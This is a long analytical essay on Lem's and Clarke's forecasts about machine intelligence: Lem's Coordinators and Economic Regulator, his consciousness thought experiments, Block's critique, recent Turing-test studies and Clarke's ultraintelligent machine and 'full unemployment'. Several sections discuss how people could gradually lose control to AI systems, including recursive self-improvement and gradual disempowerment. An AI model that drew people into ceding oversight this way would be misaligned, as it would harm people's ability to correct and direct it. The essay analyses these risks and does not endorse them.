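At the end of the chapter, Lem imagines that people gradually hand over the economy to machines. Machines called Coordinators manage production, trade and research in each region. They require higher Coordinators for whole countries or continents, and a Planetary Coordinator at the top has a human advisory board. The Coordinators' decisions about investment or energy sometimes conflict, and people have to settle the conflicts.

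The questions are too complex for people to answer unaided, so they consult machines of their own. But these may disagree with the Coordinators too, even if none is faulty, because the machines work by approximation and weigh conflicting interests differently. Lem compares them to chess players who take turns against the same opponent, since nobody expects those players all to play the same game.

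This puts the human supervisor in an absurd position. A Coordinator is worth building only if it can handle more variables than a person can, but then no person can judge its plan without another machine. The supervisor is just a messenger who carries tape between the two machines if they agree, and can only toss a coin if they disagree.

Lem writes that "final decisions can remain in human hands forever", but he doesn't think this will keep people in control. He expects that each time people reject the machines' advice, they will discover that it was better than their own decision. After several painful lessons, they will do as they are told, like well-behaved children, even though none of the machines wanted power over them.

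Lem probably wrote at least part of this passage after 1964. In the same section, he cites a 1966 Russian article and mentions a Manhattan power cut "a few years ago", presumably the blackout of November 1965. A Polish library's catalogue lists Lem's 1967 edition as enlarged.

### Checking a plan without repeating the work

Lem assumes that checking a plan is as hard as making it. Often it is much easier, as with the factors of a huge number. Suppose a mill earns 3 for each tonne of rails and 2 for each tonne of beams. It can make 4 tonnes altogether, of which at most 3 can be rails. With $x$ tonnes of rails and $y$ tonnes of beams, the limits are $x + y \le 4$ and $x \le 3$. A machine proposes 3 tonnes of rails and 1 of beams, which earns 11. To show that no plan can earn more, it doubles the first limit and adds the second:

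$$2(x + y) + x \le 2 \times 4 + 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 3x + 2y \le 11.$$

The left-hand side is what the mill earns. A supervisor can check this in a minute without knowing how the machine found the plan. Every problem of this type that has a best plan also has such a proof. With millions of products the arithmetic is longer, but a simple program can check it, as with proofs in Lean. For these problems, supervisors don't need a second Coordinator to check the first, so the regress stops.

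Many economic problems are not of this type, because their parts combine in more complicated ways or their data are uncertain. Even when the proof applies, it shows only that the plan is best for the stated goal within the stated limits. It would not have prevented the problem with the two drugs, because nobody had included the baldness drug in the calculation.

Supervisors can also do better than toss a coin when two machines disagree. Suppose three machines each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right

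$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2\%$$

of the time. But machines that learn from the same data often make the same mistakes. If all three are wrong together in 8 percent of cases, and each makes only a few further mistakes of its own, the majority is right just under 92 percent of the time, and the extra machines have added very little.

Voting among the machines works only for questions that have a right answer. Lem's machines disagree partly because they weigh people's interests differently, and those disagreements leave the supervisor a real choice. Suppose one plan gives faster growth but closes two mills, and another keeps the mills open but raises the price of steel. Voters and politicians can weigh these outcomes, rather than toss a coin, even if they can't calculate either plan. But they depend on an honest summary of the consequences, which a machine may have to write.

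It also doesn't follow that supervisors should always give way to a machine that is right more often than they are. Suppose a machine gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right, and a supervisor overrules 60 of them, correcting 40 wrong decisions and spoiling 20 good ones. The number of correct decisions rises to 970. Whether a supervisor should overrule the machine depends on which of them is right more often when they disagree. Lem assumes that it will be the machine, because it can take more into account.

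### Lem's advice and his forecast

Lem advises people to use machines to study society, for example by building more and more complex models of it, but not to put machines in charge. He wants the black box to be "an experimental training ground for the scientists", and he writes that people should always make the decisions.

One of Lem's reasons is that a regulator can only put a system into states that the system allows. If the owners of Beer's mill refuse to give up any profit, for instance, the machine may have no way to keep the economy stable except by force. Lem compares such a society to a collapsing building held together by iron clamps. Another reason is that people want to know about their society as a whole, whereas a regulator works perfectly well if each person knows only their own task. Finally, a society's goals change, so a machine that served them well at first may later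 work against them.

This advice fits badly with Lem's account of the Coordinators. He first calls rule by machines "possible yet undesirable", then argues that people won't be able to avoid it. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because something undesirable can also be unavoidable. But if his forecast is right, there isn't much point in the advice. Lem may have changed his mind between editions.

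The forecast rests on Ashby's law. Lem argues that as society becomes more complex, it needs regulators with a greater variety of responses than a human brain has. A law against machines too complex for people to check would be "pure fiction", because the economy would need them anyway. Complexity also makes failure more dangerous. A medieval city needed only food and water, but a modern one turns into a nightmare without electricity. A patient with a pacemaker needs a steady supply of batteries to survive. People therefore can't stop the machines and go back to managing for themselves.

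But the variety that Ashby's law requires can be anywhere in the system, not just in one machine at the top. Lem's own comparison with the body counts against a Planetary Coordinator. He notes that people consciously control only a small part of what goes on in their bodies. According to Majewski, Lem had written in his *Dialogues* that an organism would have no time for anything else if it had to control its heartbeat and breathing consciously. A complex economy might likewise cope by solving more problems locally. A factory with two weeks' supply of coal can ignore a one-week delay on the railway, and nobody higher up needs to know about it.

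Spare coal costs money, though, and a competitor that relies on a Coordinator could do without the spare. Lem would have a stronger case if he had based his forecast on competition, as he did with the steel mills. People would then hand over decisions to avoid losing business, even if a simpler economy could have managed without the machines.

### Whether Lem also meant central planning

Lem lived under a government that tried to run the economy from the centre, and his Economic Regulator looks a lot like a mechanical planning office. It takes in information about the whole country, decides for everybody, and works best if people don't know its plans. The chapter could therefore be read as a disguised criticism of communist Poland.

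Majewski provides some support, but only for the earlier book, the *Dialogues*. Lem openly criticizes planning in the seventh dialogue without mentioning a single name or historical event. Majewski says Lem left these out partly because he feared the censors, but mainly because his abstract ideas were hard to apply to particular cases. Konior suggests in *Existential Technologies* that the brutal history of Eastern Europe sharpened Lem's view of agency and control in the *Summa*. Neither claims that the Regulator stands for a Polish planner.

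In the *Summa*, Lem sets the examples in a capitalist country. The steel mill has private owners, and the Regulator oversees competing companies. When he lists governments that replaced self-organisation with force, he names tyranny, absolutism and fascism, but not communism. A censor would not have objected to any of this, so a cautious author would have written it whether or not he had Poland in mind. However, Lem writes in the passage on the Coordinators that countries with different political systems will all come to need such machines.

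Lem's example of the Economic Regulator goes beyond his earlier criticism, even if he was thinking of Poland. The planners in the *Dialogues* fail because of delay and overload, and a powerful enough computer might fix both. The Regulator has such a computer's advantages and still does harm, because it pursues its goal by means that nobody understands.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Sixty years later, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues described a danger similar to Lem's. They argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over more of what people now do. Ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this, even without hostile machines or a sudden leap in ability. They think the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of humanity's future.

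Lem's supervisors lose control because they can't understand the machines, whereas Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on institutions needing people less. Companies now need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to take some account of what people want. If machines did the work and generated the taxes, that pressure would weaken. Better explanations or simple proof checkers might help Lem's supervisors keep control, but they wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power.

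Lem came closest to this idea in his steel mill example. He saw that a mill run by a machine that serves only the mill will produce more efficiently than one whose machine also takes the workers into account, so the second mill will tend to go out of business in open competition. He didn't extend this argument to a society in which the mills no longer need workers.

Lem's future is also more comfortable, since his Coordinators work for people's own good and his Economic Regulator tries to keep the standard of living high. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 classification of AI dangers, describes a harsher path, in which machines take people's jobs and leave them unable to afford basic necessities. The paper classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single event that marks the failure. Lem's Coordinators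 fit that description well, but his Regulator doesn't, because a single machine causes the failure.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Lem can't assume uninterrupted progress, because he predicts in the same chapter that science will slow down when it runs out of scientists. If technology stalled at that point, society might never become complex enough to need a Planetary Coordinator. His forecast therefore depends on machines first doing much of the scientists' work.

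### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand such decisions to machines. The argument began with an Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which described a debate about whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to the report, some people at Anthropic believed that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making.

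Other companies' leaders objected. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI against a loss of "agency and control". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

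Lem had taken much the same position when he wrote that a society can't sacrifice its freedom to decide its own fate to a cybernetic regulator. Like Amodei, he distinguished governing people from doing particular tasks, and he had no objection to machines that solved individual economic or administrative problems. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) gives Amodei's examples of tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug, and writing software from start to finish. Amodei thought giving AI more freedom in such work was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives.

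The Coordinators show how this distinction could break down. Lem says they are not an "electronic God". People bring them in to watch over a few processes and then keep adding more, each for a good reason, until the machines manage almost everything. Nobody ever votes to hand over the government, so even a sincere promise never to do so wouldn't prevent this.

Software is a good example because it includes the programs companies use to build the next AI models. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said its model Claude had already written more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. That figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do, so it is not evidence of a handover. Amodei also said that AI's ability to improve itself may need limits, which suggests he doesn't think every technical task is safe to delegate.

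With Lem's Coordinators, whether people could reject a machine's plan without seriously harming themselves matters much more than who has the legal right to decide. A government could test this by having officials run a railway or a hospital's supply system without the machine for a few days each year, and by recording how often they overrule it and what happens when they do. If the officials can no longer manage alone, or if overruling the machine leads to results they regret, Lem's forecast has come true for that service.

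## Lem on conscious machines and artificial believers

Lem's Coordinators could run an economy without anyone knowing whether they feel anything. He writes in the same chapter that consciousness is not a technological problem, because an engineer only cares whether a machine works. But consciousness matters when an owner wants to scrap an old machine because repairs cost too much. If the machine is conscious, the owner would be destroying a person. The machine's protests wouldn't prove that it is conscious, since anyone could fit a gramophone with a record that cries "Oh, please, save my life!"

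### The Cosmic Gramophone

Lem thinks people can tell such a gramophone from an intelligent machine only by talking to it, so he borrows Turing's imitation game. Turing had asked whether machines could think. Lem goes further and concludes that a machine nobody can tell from a person is conscious. He gives no argument for this step, and then describes a machine that seems to be a counterexample.

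Lem's Cosmic Gramophone is an imaginary record player the size of a planet, with a hundred trillion recorded answers. The sound of a question starts the matching record, and nothing in the machine understands the question or the answer. An average person answers fewer than a trillion questions in a lifetime, so the collection seems large enough to imitate one. If behaviour were the only test of consciousness, the Gramophone would be conscious, a conclusion Lem considers nonsense.

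Lem's solution is to ask better questions. An interrogator on the telephone tells the machine a joke, and it laughs. Later the interrogator asks it to repeat the joke in its own words. The right answer depends on what the interrogator said earlier, so the designer needs a recording for every course the conversation might take.

Suppose the interrogator can choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn. The number of different conversations after ten turns is

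$$1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}.$$

Lem's hundred trillion ($10^{14}$) recordings are enough for four turns but not for five, which need $10^{15}$. If each recording weighed a gram, the collection for ten turns would weigh about half as much as Jupiter, and the collection for twelve would weigh 500 times as much as the Sun. So Lem is right that the recordings probably wouldn't fit in the solar system.

When the machine fails, its designer adds a memory. The next interrogator asks "Was it nice outside yesterday?" and then rephrases the question, so the designer adds a way to recognise that both versions mean the same thing. Each repair replaces stored answers with a way to work them out, until the designer has built an ordinary intelligent machine. Lem keeps his rule because nobody could build a Gramophone that passed the test.

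### Block's list of every conversation

The American philosopher Ned Block later asked what would follow if somebody could build a machine with a stored response to everything. John McCarthy and Claude Shannon had mentioned such a machine before either Lem or Block, in their 1956 preface to the volume that contained Ashby's paper on the intelligence amplifier. Lem may have found the idea there.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a version in which programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour. They keep those in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps as the replies of Block's Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so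 on.

This machine would pass Lem's joke test, because the list includes conversations in which Aunt Bertha retells the joke. Block still says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block considers the objection that his list would be impossibly long. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, and each could be any of $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences, there would be $10^{1500}$ conversations. He answers that he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to anything, and that a counterexample of any size is enough to refute a definition if it involves no contradiction.

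Lem asks what an interrogator can learn about a machine that someone could actually build. A long enough conversation with such a machine rules out stored answers, so it is good evidence that the machine works its answers out. Block concludes that answers alone never settle whether a system is intelligent, because intelligence depends partly on how the system produces them. Both can be right, just as a banknote is genuine because a central bank issued it, but a shopkeeper can still judge it by its appearance as long as forgers can't make perfect copies.

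Block also gives a reason to doubt the interrogators. Real people misread questions, get bored and change the subject, so a machine that only has to match them might need far fewer stored conversations and some tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA picked out key words such as "father" and turned them into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

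Lem and Block would disagree about a computer that worked out everything a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It would have no list of replies and could retell a joke, so by Lem's rule it would be conscious. Block doubts that it would even be intelligent, though his argument doesn't address consciousness.

### Ten thousand models and a brain in several cities

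Lem supposes that the designer puts each failed machine in a museum and builds the next from scratch, until there are 10,000 of them. Model 7,852 laughs at a joke but can only say that it was funny, while model 9,973 can explain why. Lem doesn't place the start of consciousness between the two, because many people laugh at jokes they can't explain. He concludes that consciousness increases along the series, from none in the first model to full consciousness in the last.

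The series alone doesn't prove this. Somebody could cool a glass of water from 5 °C to −5 °C in 10,000 equal steps, and the water would still freeze partway through. Consciousness may increase gradually, like the cooling, or begin at a certain point, like the freezing. That depends on what produces consciousness, which Lem doesn't say. Lem also ranks the museum's machines by how well they understand jokes, although he insists that he isn't asking whether a machine is intelligent. A machine's intelligence might not show how much it feels, or whether it feels anything.

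Lem has better evidence from brain disease, which can gradually destroy neurons and weaken consciousness. This suggests a person can be more or less conscious. There could still be a sharp boundary between a little consciousness and none, just as a lamp with a dimmer has many levels of brightness but is either on or off.

The American writer Douglas Hofstadter holds a similar view to Lem's. Physics World's *going loopy over consciousness*, a review of one of his books, describes the idea of "differently sized souls", in which children have smaller souls than adults, and animals have tiny ones. Degrees of consciousness don't make the scrap-yard decision easier, because the owner of model 5,000 would have to decide how much a partly conscious machine matters, and Lem offers no way to measure that.

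He next imagines an electronic brain whose parts are in Moscow, Paris, Melbourne and Yokohama. Separately they are "psychologically dead", but telephone wires join them into one personality. Asking which city its consciousness is in makes no more sense than asking where a game of postal chess takes place.

Such a brain would be slow. Moscow and Melbourne are about 14,400 kilometres apart, and a signal in a cable travels at most 200,000 kilometres a second or so, so it takes about 0.07 seconds to get from one to the other. If every step of a thought took that long instead of a thousandth of a second, a one-second thought would last more than a minute. But Lem's argument doesn't depend on speed. The example shows that if a machine can have a mind at all, that mind needn't be in one place.

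### Experimental metaphysics

Lem also wants to build machines that invent religions, a project he calls "experimental metaphysics". He calls a belief metaphysical if nobody can test it, such as a belief in nirvana. Scientists can still study the conditions in which such beliefs arise. In cybernetic terms, a believer is a homeostat whose picture of the world no longer changes in response to new evidence.

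Such a picture can be useful even if it is false. Lem cites doctors who painted warts with a neutral dye and assured their patients that the warts would disappear, which they often did. He adds that a doctor couldn't cure himself this way, because he would know it was only dye.

The experiment needs a computer that runs two linked processes, one for the organisms and one for their world. Lem compares it to a dream, in which a single brain produces both the palaces and the people in them, except that any expert can look into the computer's world. The organisms have senses and some means of acting, but their brains start out blank. The experimenter gives them a tendency to adapt but no beliefs. He can then change their bodies or the laws of their world, for example by allowing miracles.

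Lem expects beings with weak, mortal bodies to console themselves with the idea of eternal perfection. Since they can't learn everything while they live, many will come to believe in a soul that can. When they ask where they came from, some will infer a creator. Others will become atheists, and the believers will split into sects. Hiding their mortality from them wouldn't necessarily end religion. They might decide that living forever was keeping them out of a better world, which they could reach only by suicide.

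An experimenter could test some of this by running 100 populations of short-lived beings and 100 of long-lived ones in the same kind of world. If 60 of the short-lived populations came to believe in an afterlife and only 20 of the long-lived ones did, that would support Lem's idea that religion compensates for mortality. If the numbers were about equal, that would count against it.

Today's language models would be poor subjects for the experiment because they learn from human writing, which is full of religion. Lem anticipated something like this when he wrote that a thinking machine brought up among religious people would adopt their faith and demand the same rights as other believers. The experimenter would therefore need beings who had never encountered human ideas, and would then have to work out what those beings meant by their words.

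Here Lem doesn't mention the irony that the beings in his experiment who infer a creator are right and the atheists are wrong. Their creator is a scientist with a computer, which isn't quite what the believers have in mind. The believers may still have reached the truth for a bad reason, such as fear of death. Lem accepts the general point that explaining where a belief came from doesn't show whether it is true.

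### "Non Serviam"

Lem returned to the idea in "Non Serviam" (Latin for "I will not serve"), one of the reviews of nonexistent books in *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971). The invented book is by a Professor James Dobb, who works in "personetics", the science of creating conscious beings, called personoids, inside a computer.

The story describes the simulated world in more detail than the essay does. The programmer runs the world's early history so fast that a few minutes outside correspond to aeons inside. The world has dimensions but no space, because its dimensions are only mathematical consequences of axioms the programmer chose.

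The story is much vaguer about how the personoids become conscious. According to an essay on it in the Dutch literary magazine De Revisor, somebody has to build contradictions into their logic, like those in human beings. Lem doesn't say how, giving as his reason that Professor Dobb doesn't go into it either.

But the story lets the personoids argue for themselves. In the essay they would be experimental subjects whose beliefs somebody records. Here they discuss whether they owe anything to a possible creator, and one of them argues much as the French philosopher Blaise Pascal did in his famous wager. If a creator exists with probability $p$ and gives believers a reward $R$, while belief costs $c$, then belief is a good bet when

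$$pR > c.$$

With an infinite reward, this holds however small $p$ is, as long as it isn't zero.

A personoid called Adan objects to the reward, arguing that an all-powerful creator who wanted belief could have made his existence certain. Since he didn't, he can't justly reward those who guessed right or punish those who guessed wrong. If the reward doesn't depend on belief, a believer only loses $c$. Adan concludes that personoids should base their ethics on their life together and serve nobody but themselves. An unjust creator might punish them anyway, but Adan could reply that such a creator wouldn't deserve their service.

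Adan's argument depends on the personoids' uncertainty. A Polish article on Lem's vision of future humanity, *Stanisława Lema wizja człowieka przyszłości*, rightly calls them unaware of their synthetic condition. A blog post, *non serviam* (2026), says they recognise that their existence is simulated, but that would give them the certainty Adan complains they lack.

Dobb, the creator the personoids are discussing, listens to them. He could reveal himself or add an afterlife, but he thinks he has no right to ask for gratitude. His university pays for the electricity and will one day tell him to switch off the machine, which will end the personoids' world. He intends to delay the shutdown as long as he can, and takes no credit for it.

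The experimenter in the essay has no such worries. Lem suggests limiting the beings' bodies to see what consolations they invent, and doesn't ask whether anyone may do this to beings who can suffer. A few pages later he raises the problem of scrapping a conscious machine, but he doesn't connect it with the believers. In the story, the scientist who runs the experiment also has to decide what he owes its subjects.

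### The artificial people nobody needed

Some people have wanted to make an electronic copy of a living brain, which Lem thought nobody would bother to do. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, set out to simulate a whole human brain but ended without doing so. Its founders hoped to learn about the brain and its diseases, a motive that Lem overlooks when he calls artificial people unnecessary.

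Lem also thought robots with nearly human personalities were unlikely, except perhaps in electronic brothels like those in a novel by the American writer Fritz Leiber. Companies now sell chatbots as friends and romantic partners, which partly matches his exception, though most of these chatbots are only text or a voice, without the bodies Leiber imagined.

Today's assistants also talk like people without being copies of anybody's brain. Engineers trained them to predict human writing, which also made their conversation humanlike. Customers wanted machines they could instruct in ordinary language, much as Lem had hoped perceptrons would spare operators from translating every task. His forecast has held so far for copied brains, but it is a poor guide to how human a useful machine would seem.

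Some researchers now build systems to imitate particular people. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to imitate a member of the research team, using a language model and ten years of that person's messages. The suggested uses for such systems include answering a person's email and, after the person has died, advising their grandchildren.

They tested the system with a "Personal Imitation Game". An interrogator chats with two unnamed participants for up to ten minutes, then decides which one is a particular person the interrogator knows. The three discuss a set problem, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Twenty friends and colleagues of the author being imitated took part. Interrogators chose the system over friends imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20.

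Neither result differs reliably from chance. A person tossing a coin would get at least 13 out of 20 right about 13 percent of the time, and would need 15 for a significant result by the usual two-sided test. The rules also forbade personal questions that would have made the game too easy, such as what the interrogator had given the author for a birthday. Lem's interrogator caught the Gramophone precisely by asking about something it should have remembered.

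Other attempts to copy individuals have been less successful. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a set of 19 studies in which models received each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The models' later answers had a correlation of only 0.20 with the person's own, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation. In another project, the imitations worked much better on strangers than on acquaintances.

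### What the imitation games leave open

Imitating people in general is easier. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's three-player game with undergraduates and people recruited online. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike character, interrogators took it for the human in 73 percent of games. They took ELIZA for the human in 23 percent.

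Each game lasted only five minutes, which the interrogator had to divide between the two conversations. That may well be too short to tell a joke, change the subject and return to the joke. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), a critique of such experiments, reports that some models also passed in a repeat with fifteen-minute games, though by a narrower margin, and that another attempt at the three-player game produced a contrasting result.

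Today's models, however, aren't Cosmic Gramophones. A network with a few trillion weights can't contain $10^{30}$ recorded answers, and these models can retell a joke they have just read. By Lem's reasoning they must work out their replies, so they have at least some of the intelligence he was testing for. Block could agree, since he writes that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it.

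The game measures which player seems more human to an interrogator, not which player is conscious. Each time GPT-4.5 won, the interrogator had decided that a real person was the machine. This happened in 73 percent of its games, although nobody doubts that those people were conscious.

The same model also did worse without instructions to adopt a character. Jones and Bergen found that without them it did about as well as a human among the people recruited online, but not among the undergraduates. The weaker result needn't count against its intelligence because, as Block points out, an intelligent being can have the capacity to answer sensibly without using it. But it would be odd to conclude that a few lines of instructions had made the model conscious.

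As Harnad (1991) explains in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the only way to know for certain that another body has a mind is to be that body, so in practice everybody has to judge partly by behaviour, using some form of Turing test. We have further evidence about other people, because they have brains like ours and learned to talk about pain while they were sometimes in pain.

A language model learned those words from people's writing. It could beg for its life whether or not it felt anything, and a longer conversation wouldn't show whether it did, because the model can keep producing suitable replies either way. Researchers would have to know what to look for to follow Block's advice and look inside. They can rule out a list of stored conversations, but they have no agreed theory of which calculations, if any, are conscious.

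## Clarke on the ultraintelligent machine, 1964 to 1999

After the first edition of *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke wrote and spoke more about when an intelligent machine would arrive, how fast it would improve, and how people would then spend their days. He took little interest in whether it would have feelings.

### The broadcast of 1964

Clarke described the world he expected after 2000 in "The Knowledge Explosion", an episode of the BBC series *Horizon*. Dangerous Minds' *Predictions about the year 2000 by Arthur C. Clarke from 1964* dates the episode to September 1964. Some of his predictions have held up well. Fortune (2024) quotes his forecasts that people would communicate instead of commuting and that surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients in New Zealand.

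He also told viewers that the most intelligent inhabitants of this world would be machines. O'Toole (2026) transcribes the passage in *Quote Origin*. Clarke calls the computers of 1964 "complete morons", but expects them to start thinking within another generation and eventually to outthink their makers. He does not find this depressing. He argues that people superseded the Neanderthals and the Cro-Magnons, and should feel privileged to be "stepping stones to higher things" in turn.

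The Cro-Magnons are a bad example, because they were early members of our own species and nobody superseded them. The Neanderthals did disappear, though many living people carry a little of their DNA. In any case, the survivors are the ones who call the change an improvement, as Clarke half admits when he says "we presume" we are an improvement.

Clarke added that mechanical evolution would be thousands of times faster than biological evolution. For hardware, this was an underestimate. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over three million years, doubling about every 1.9 million years. In Arsov's extracts from *Profiles*, the number of components engineers could pack into a cubic foot rises at least a thousandfold from the 1950s to the 1970s. A thousandfold gain over twenty years means doubling every two years, about a million times faster than the brain grew.

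But neither brain size nor how tightly components are packed measures intelligence. Clarke's own wording suggests this, since in the 1999 edition he writes that computers have grown a millionfold since the 1940s but still calls most of them morons.

### Where the word came from

The term "ultraintelligent machine" comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Turing on wartime codes and later advised on the film *2001*. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. His paper on the first such machine came out in 1965, three years after *Profiles*. The term does not appear in Arsov's extracts from the chapter on machines, even in their 1999 wording, but it may appear elsewhere in the chapter.

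Clarke was certainly using the word "ultraintelligent" by 1968. StarDate's *Arthur C. Clarke* quotes a radio interview from that year in which he says that ultraintelligent machines may supersede people, and that "pure energy, or spirit" may then supersede the machines. He also used the word throughout his essay *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, December 1968). He had already claimed in 1962 that machines would become much more intelligent than their builders, and Good gave him an explanation of how this could happen quickly.

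### The brain as proof

The essay begins with Clarke's own argument that everybody already knows one thinking machine, because everybody has a brain, and "if the brain is not a machine, what is it?" He adds that even if brains differ in some basic way from anything lifeless, a machine might still do the same work, just as aeroplanes, without feathers or muscles, fly better than birds.

If matter thinks under ordinary physical laws, no law forbids another physical system from thinking. That is a good reply to the claim that thinking machines are impossible, but it doesn't show that a digital computer can think, or when anyone will build one that does.

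Clarke supports the argument with a stronger claim from a book by MacGowan and Ordway, that a general-purpose computer can think by any explicit definition of thinking. This is false as stated, because someone could explicitly define thinking as something that only living cells do. The claim holds for definitions that describe a task precisely enough for a program to carry it out, but most of the disagreement is about whether thinking consists only of carrying out such tasks.

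Clarke was shrewder about how people would react. He wrote that no one really doubted that a computer would become world chess champion, and that die-hards would then say chess had never involved real thinking. He also expected people to go on playing chess among themselves, and they have.

### The chain reaction

Clarke writes that once machines become intelligent, they will rapidly improve themselves in "a kind of chain reaction". He expects the intelligent machine to give way to the ultraintelligent one after very few generations of computers, each perhaps lasting only a few months.

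Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people in all intellectual activities can design a better machine than people can. That machine can then design an even better one. Clarke keeps the conclusion but leaves out most of this reasoning.

A chain reaction can also die out. In uranium it continues only if each fission sets off, on average, at least one more. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 percent to a machine's original ability, and each later redesign adds $k$ times as much as the one before. If $k$ is less than one, the total gain is

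$$10\% \times (1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{10\%}{1-k}.$$

With $k = 0.5$ the machine never improves by more than 20 percent, however many generations follow, whereas with $k = 1.5$ the tenth redesign alone adds 384 percent. Clarke gives no reason to expect the second case. Lem's figures, in which each discovery takes more work than the last, are a reason to suspect the first, though a cleverer designer might make up for harder problems. The figure of a few months per generation is also a guess. A machine might rewrite its own software in that time, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

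Clarke held on to the idea longer than to any of the dates he predicted. In WPSU's *Sir Arthur C. Clarke's Vision of the Computer-Dominated Future* he says on camera that people are "creating our own successors", and his reason is again that systems will one day keep improving themselves.

### What Clarke did with Good and Minsky

Clarke quotes Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make. In Good's 1965 paper, this holds only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Clarke quotes the remark without that condition and focuses on the word "need". He writes that people have mostly done what necessity forced on them, and that the machine will make them think about what their lives are for.

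Clarke does find a flaw in Good's comparison of building the machine to playing with fire. Good had observed that fire once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replies that this time "we may be the 'other animals'", and tells the reader to look at what happened to them. His reply is a joke, but also a better argument than Good's. It is hard to reconcile with his confidence in 1962 that greater intelligence brings greater cooperation.

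Clarke takes from Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, the claim that machines would not stop improving once they were nearly as intelligent as people. Lem makes much the same claim. Minsky also says that it is hard to tell how close the threshold is, and leaves open whether people could keep control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke calls that last phrase ominous and complains that hardly anyone has studied the problem, then moves on to unemployment.

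### Full unemployment

Clarke thought that politicians who promise full employment should instead prepare for "full unemployment", because well before the end of the twenty-first century even superior people would be unable to sell their talents. He borrowed the more cheerful part of this argument from the science writer Nigel Calder, who argued that work began with farming and that people would now have to "disinvent" it. Clarke's partly comic details include a basic income from birth of 1,000 New Dollars a year, equal to $100,000 in 1984 money.

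Clarke was serious in predicting that the handyman, the gardener, the construction worker and the fisherman would be the last to lose their jobs to machines. No two of their tasks are quite the same, so they need mobility, dexterity and alertness, but they don't have to process much data. He therefore expected office work to go first. Twenty years later the roboticist Hans Moravec made famous a similar observation that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

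The abilities of machines have so far fit this well. Anthropic's model Claude writes most of the company's code. A robot can mow a lawn, which is much the same job every week, but machines offer gardeners little competition at a job that includes pruning a neglected rose bed, mending the fence and noticing the wasps' nest.

AI's effect on jobs is harder to judge than its abilities, and economists still disagree about how many jobs it has eliminated. If a company's accounts office shrinks from 100 people to 90, software may have replaced ten clerks, or the company may have hired too many in a boom. Comparing clerks with gardeners would help account for a general slump, which hurts both. But clerks, unlike gardeners, can also lose their jobs to cheaper workers abroad. Clarke's own broadcast suggests this explanation, because if people can do a job from home over a wire, someone in another country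 often can too.

"Unsalable" is also too strong. If a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for 50 pence, the clerk can still sell that hour, but only for about 50 pence. Clarke's forecast holds only if wages fall below what people can live on, and for that to happen machines must be cheap and plentiful as well as better at the work.

Clarke departed from his list a year or two later in a talk at Caltech, where he said that society already had no function for manual labourers and would soon have none for people with only clerical or executive skills. *July 20, 2019*, a 1986 book published under his name, predicted that robots would be doing heavy construction work by 2019. Arb, a research group that scored hundreds of old forecasts, marked this one correct because a Japanese company was building a dam with robots.

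Arb also gave the book full marks for saying that computers would eliminate some clerical jobs, noting that this had not raised overall unemployment. It gave no marks for the forecast that thousands of programmers would have to retrain once computers could program computers. That score was fair for 2019 but already looks harsh.

In the essay, Clarke feared for his gardeners for a different reason. He thought educated apes would compete for their jobs. At Caltech he proposed breeding a chimpanzee with ten times the intelligence and a better disposition, which would solve the servant problem until the animals formed unions. He was joking about the unions, but he seems to have meant the proposal seriously.

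### A million people

Clarke asks how many people there should be if machines do all the work. He starts from a remark by the astronomer Fred Hoyle that the world needn't hold more people than one person could get to know in a lifetime. Clarke puts that number at 10,000 to 100,000, which is reasonable, since someone who met a new person every day for seventy years would meet about 25,000. Clarke then allows generously for duplication and special talents, and arrives at a population of one million.

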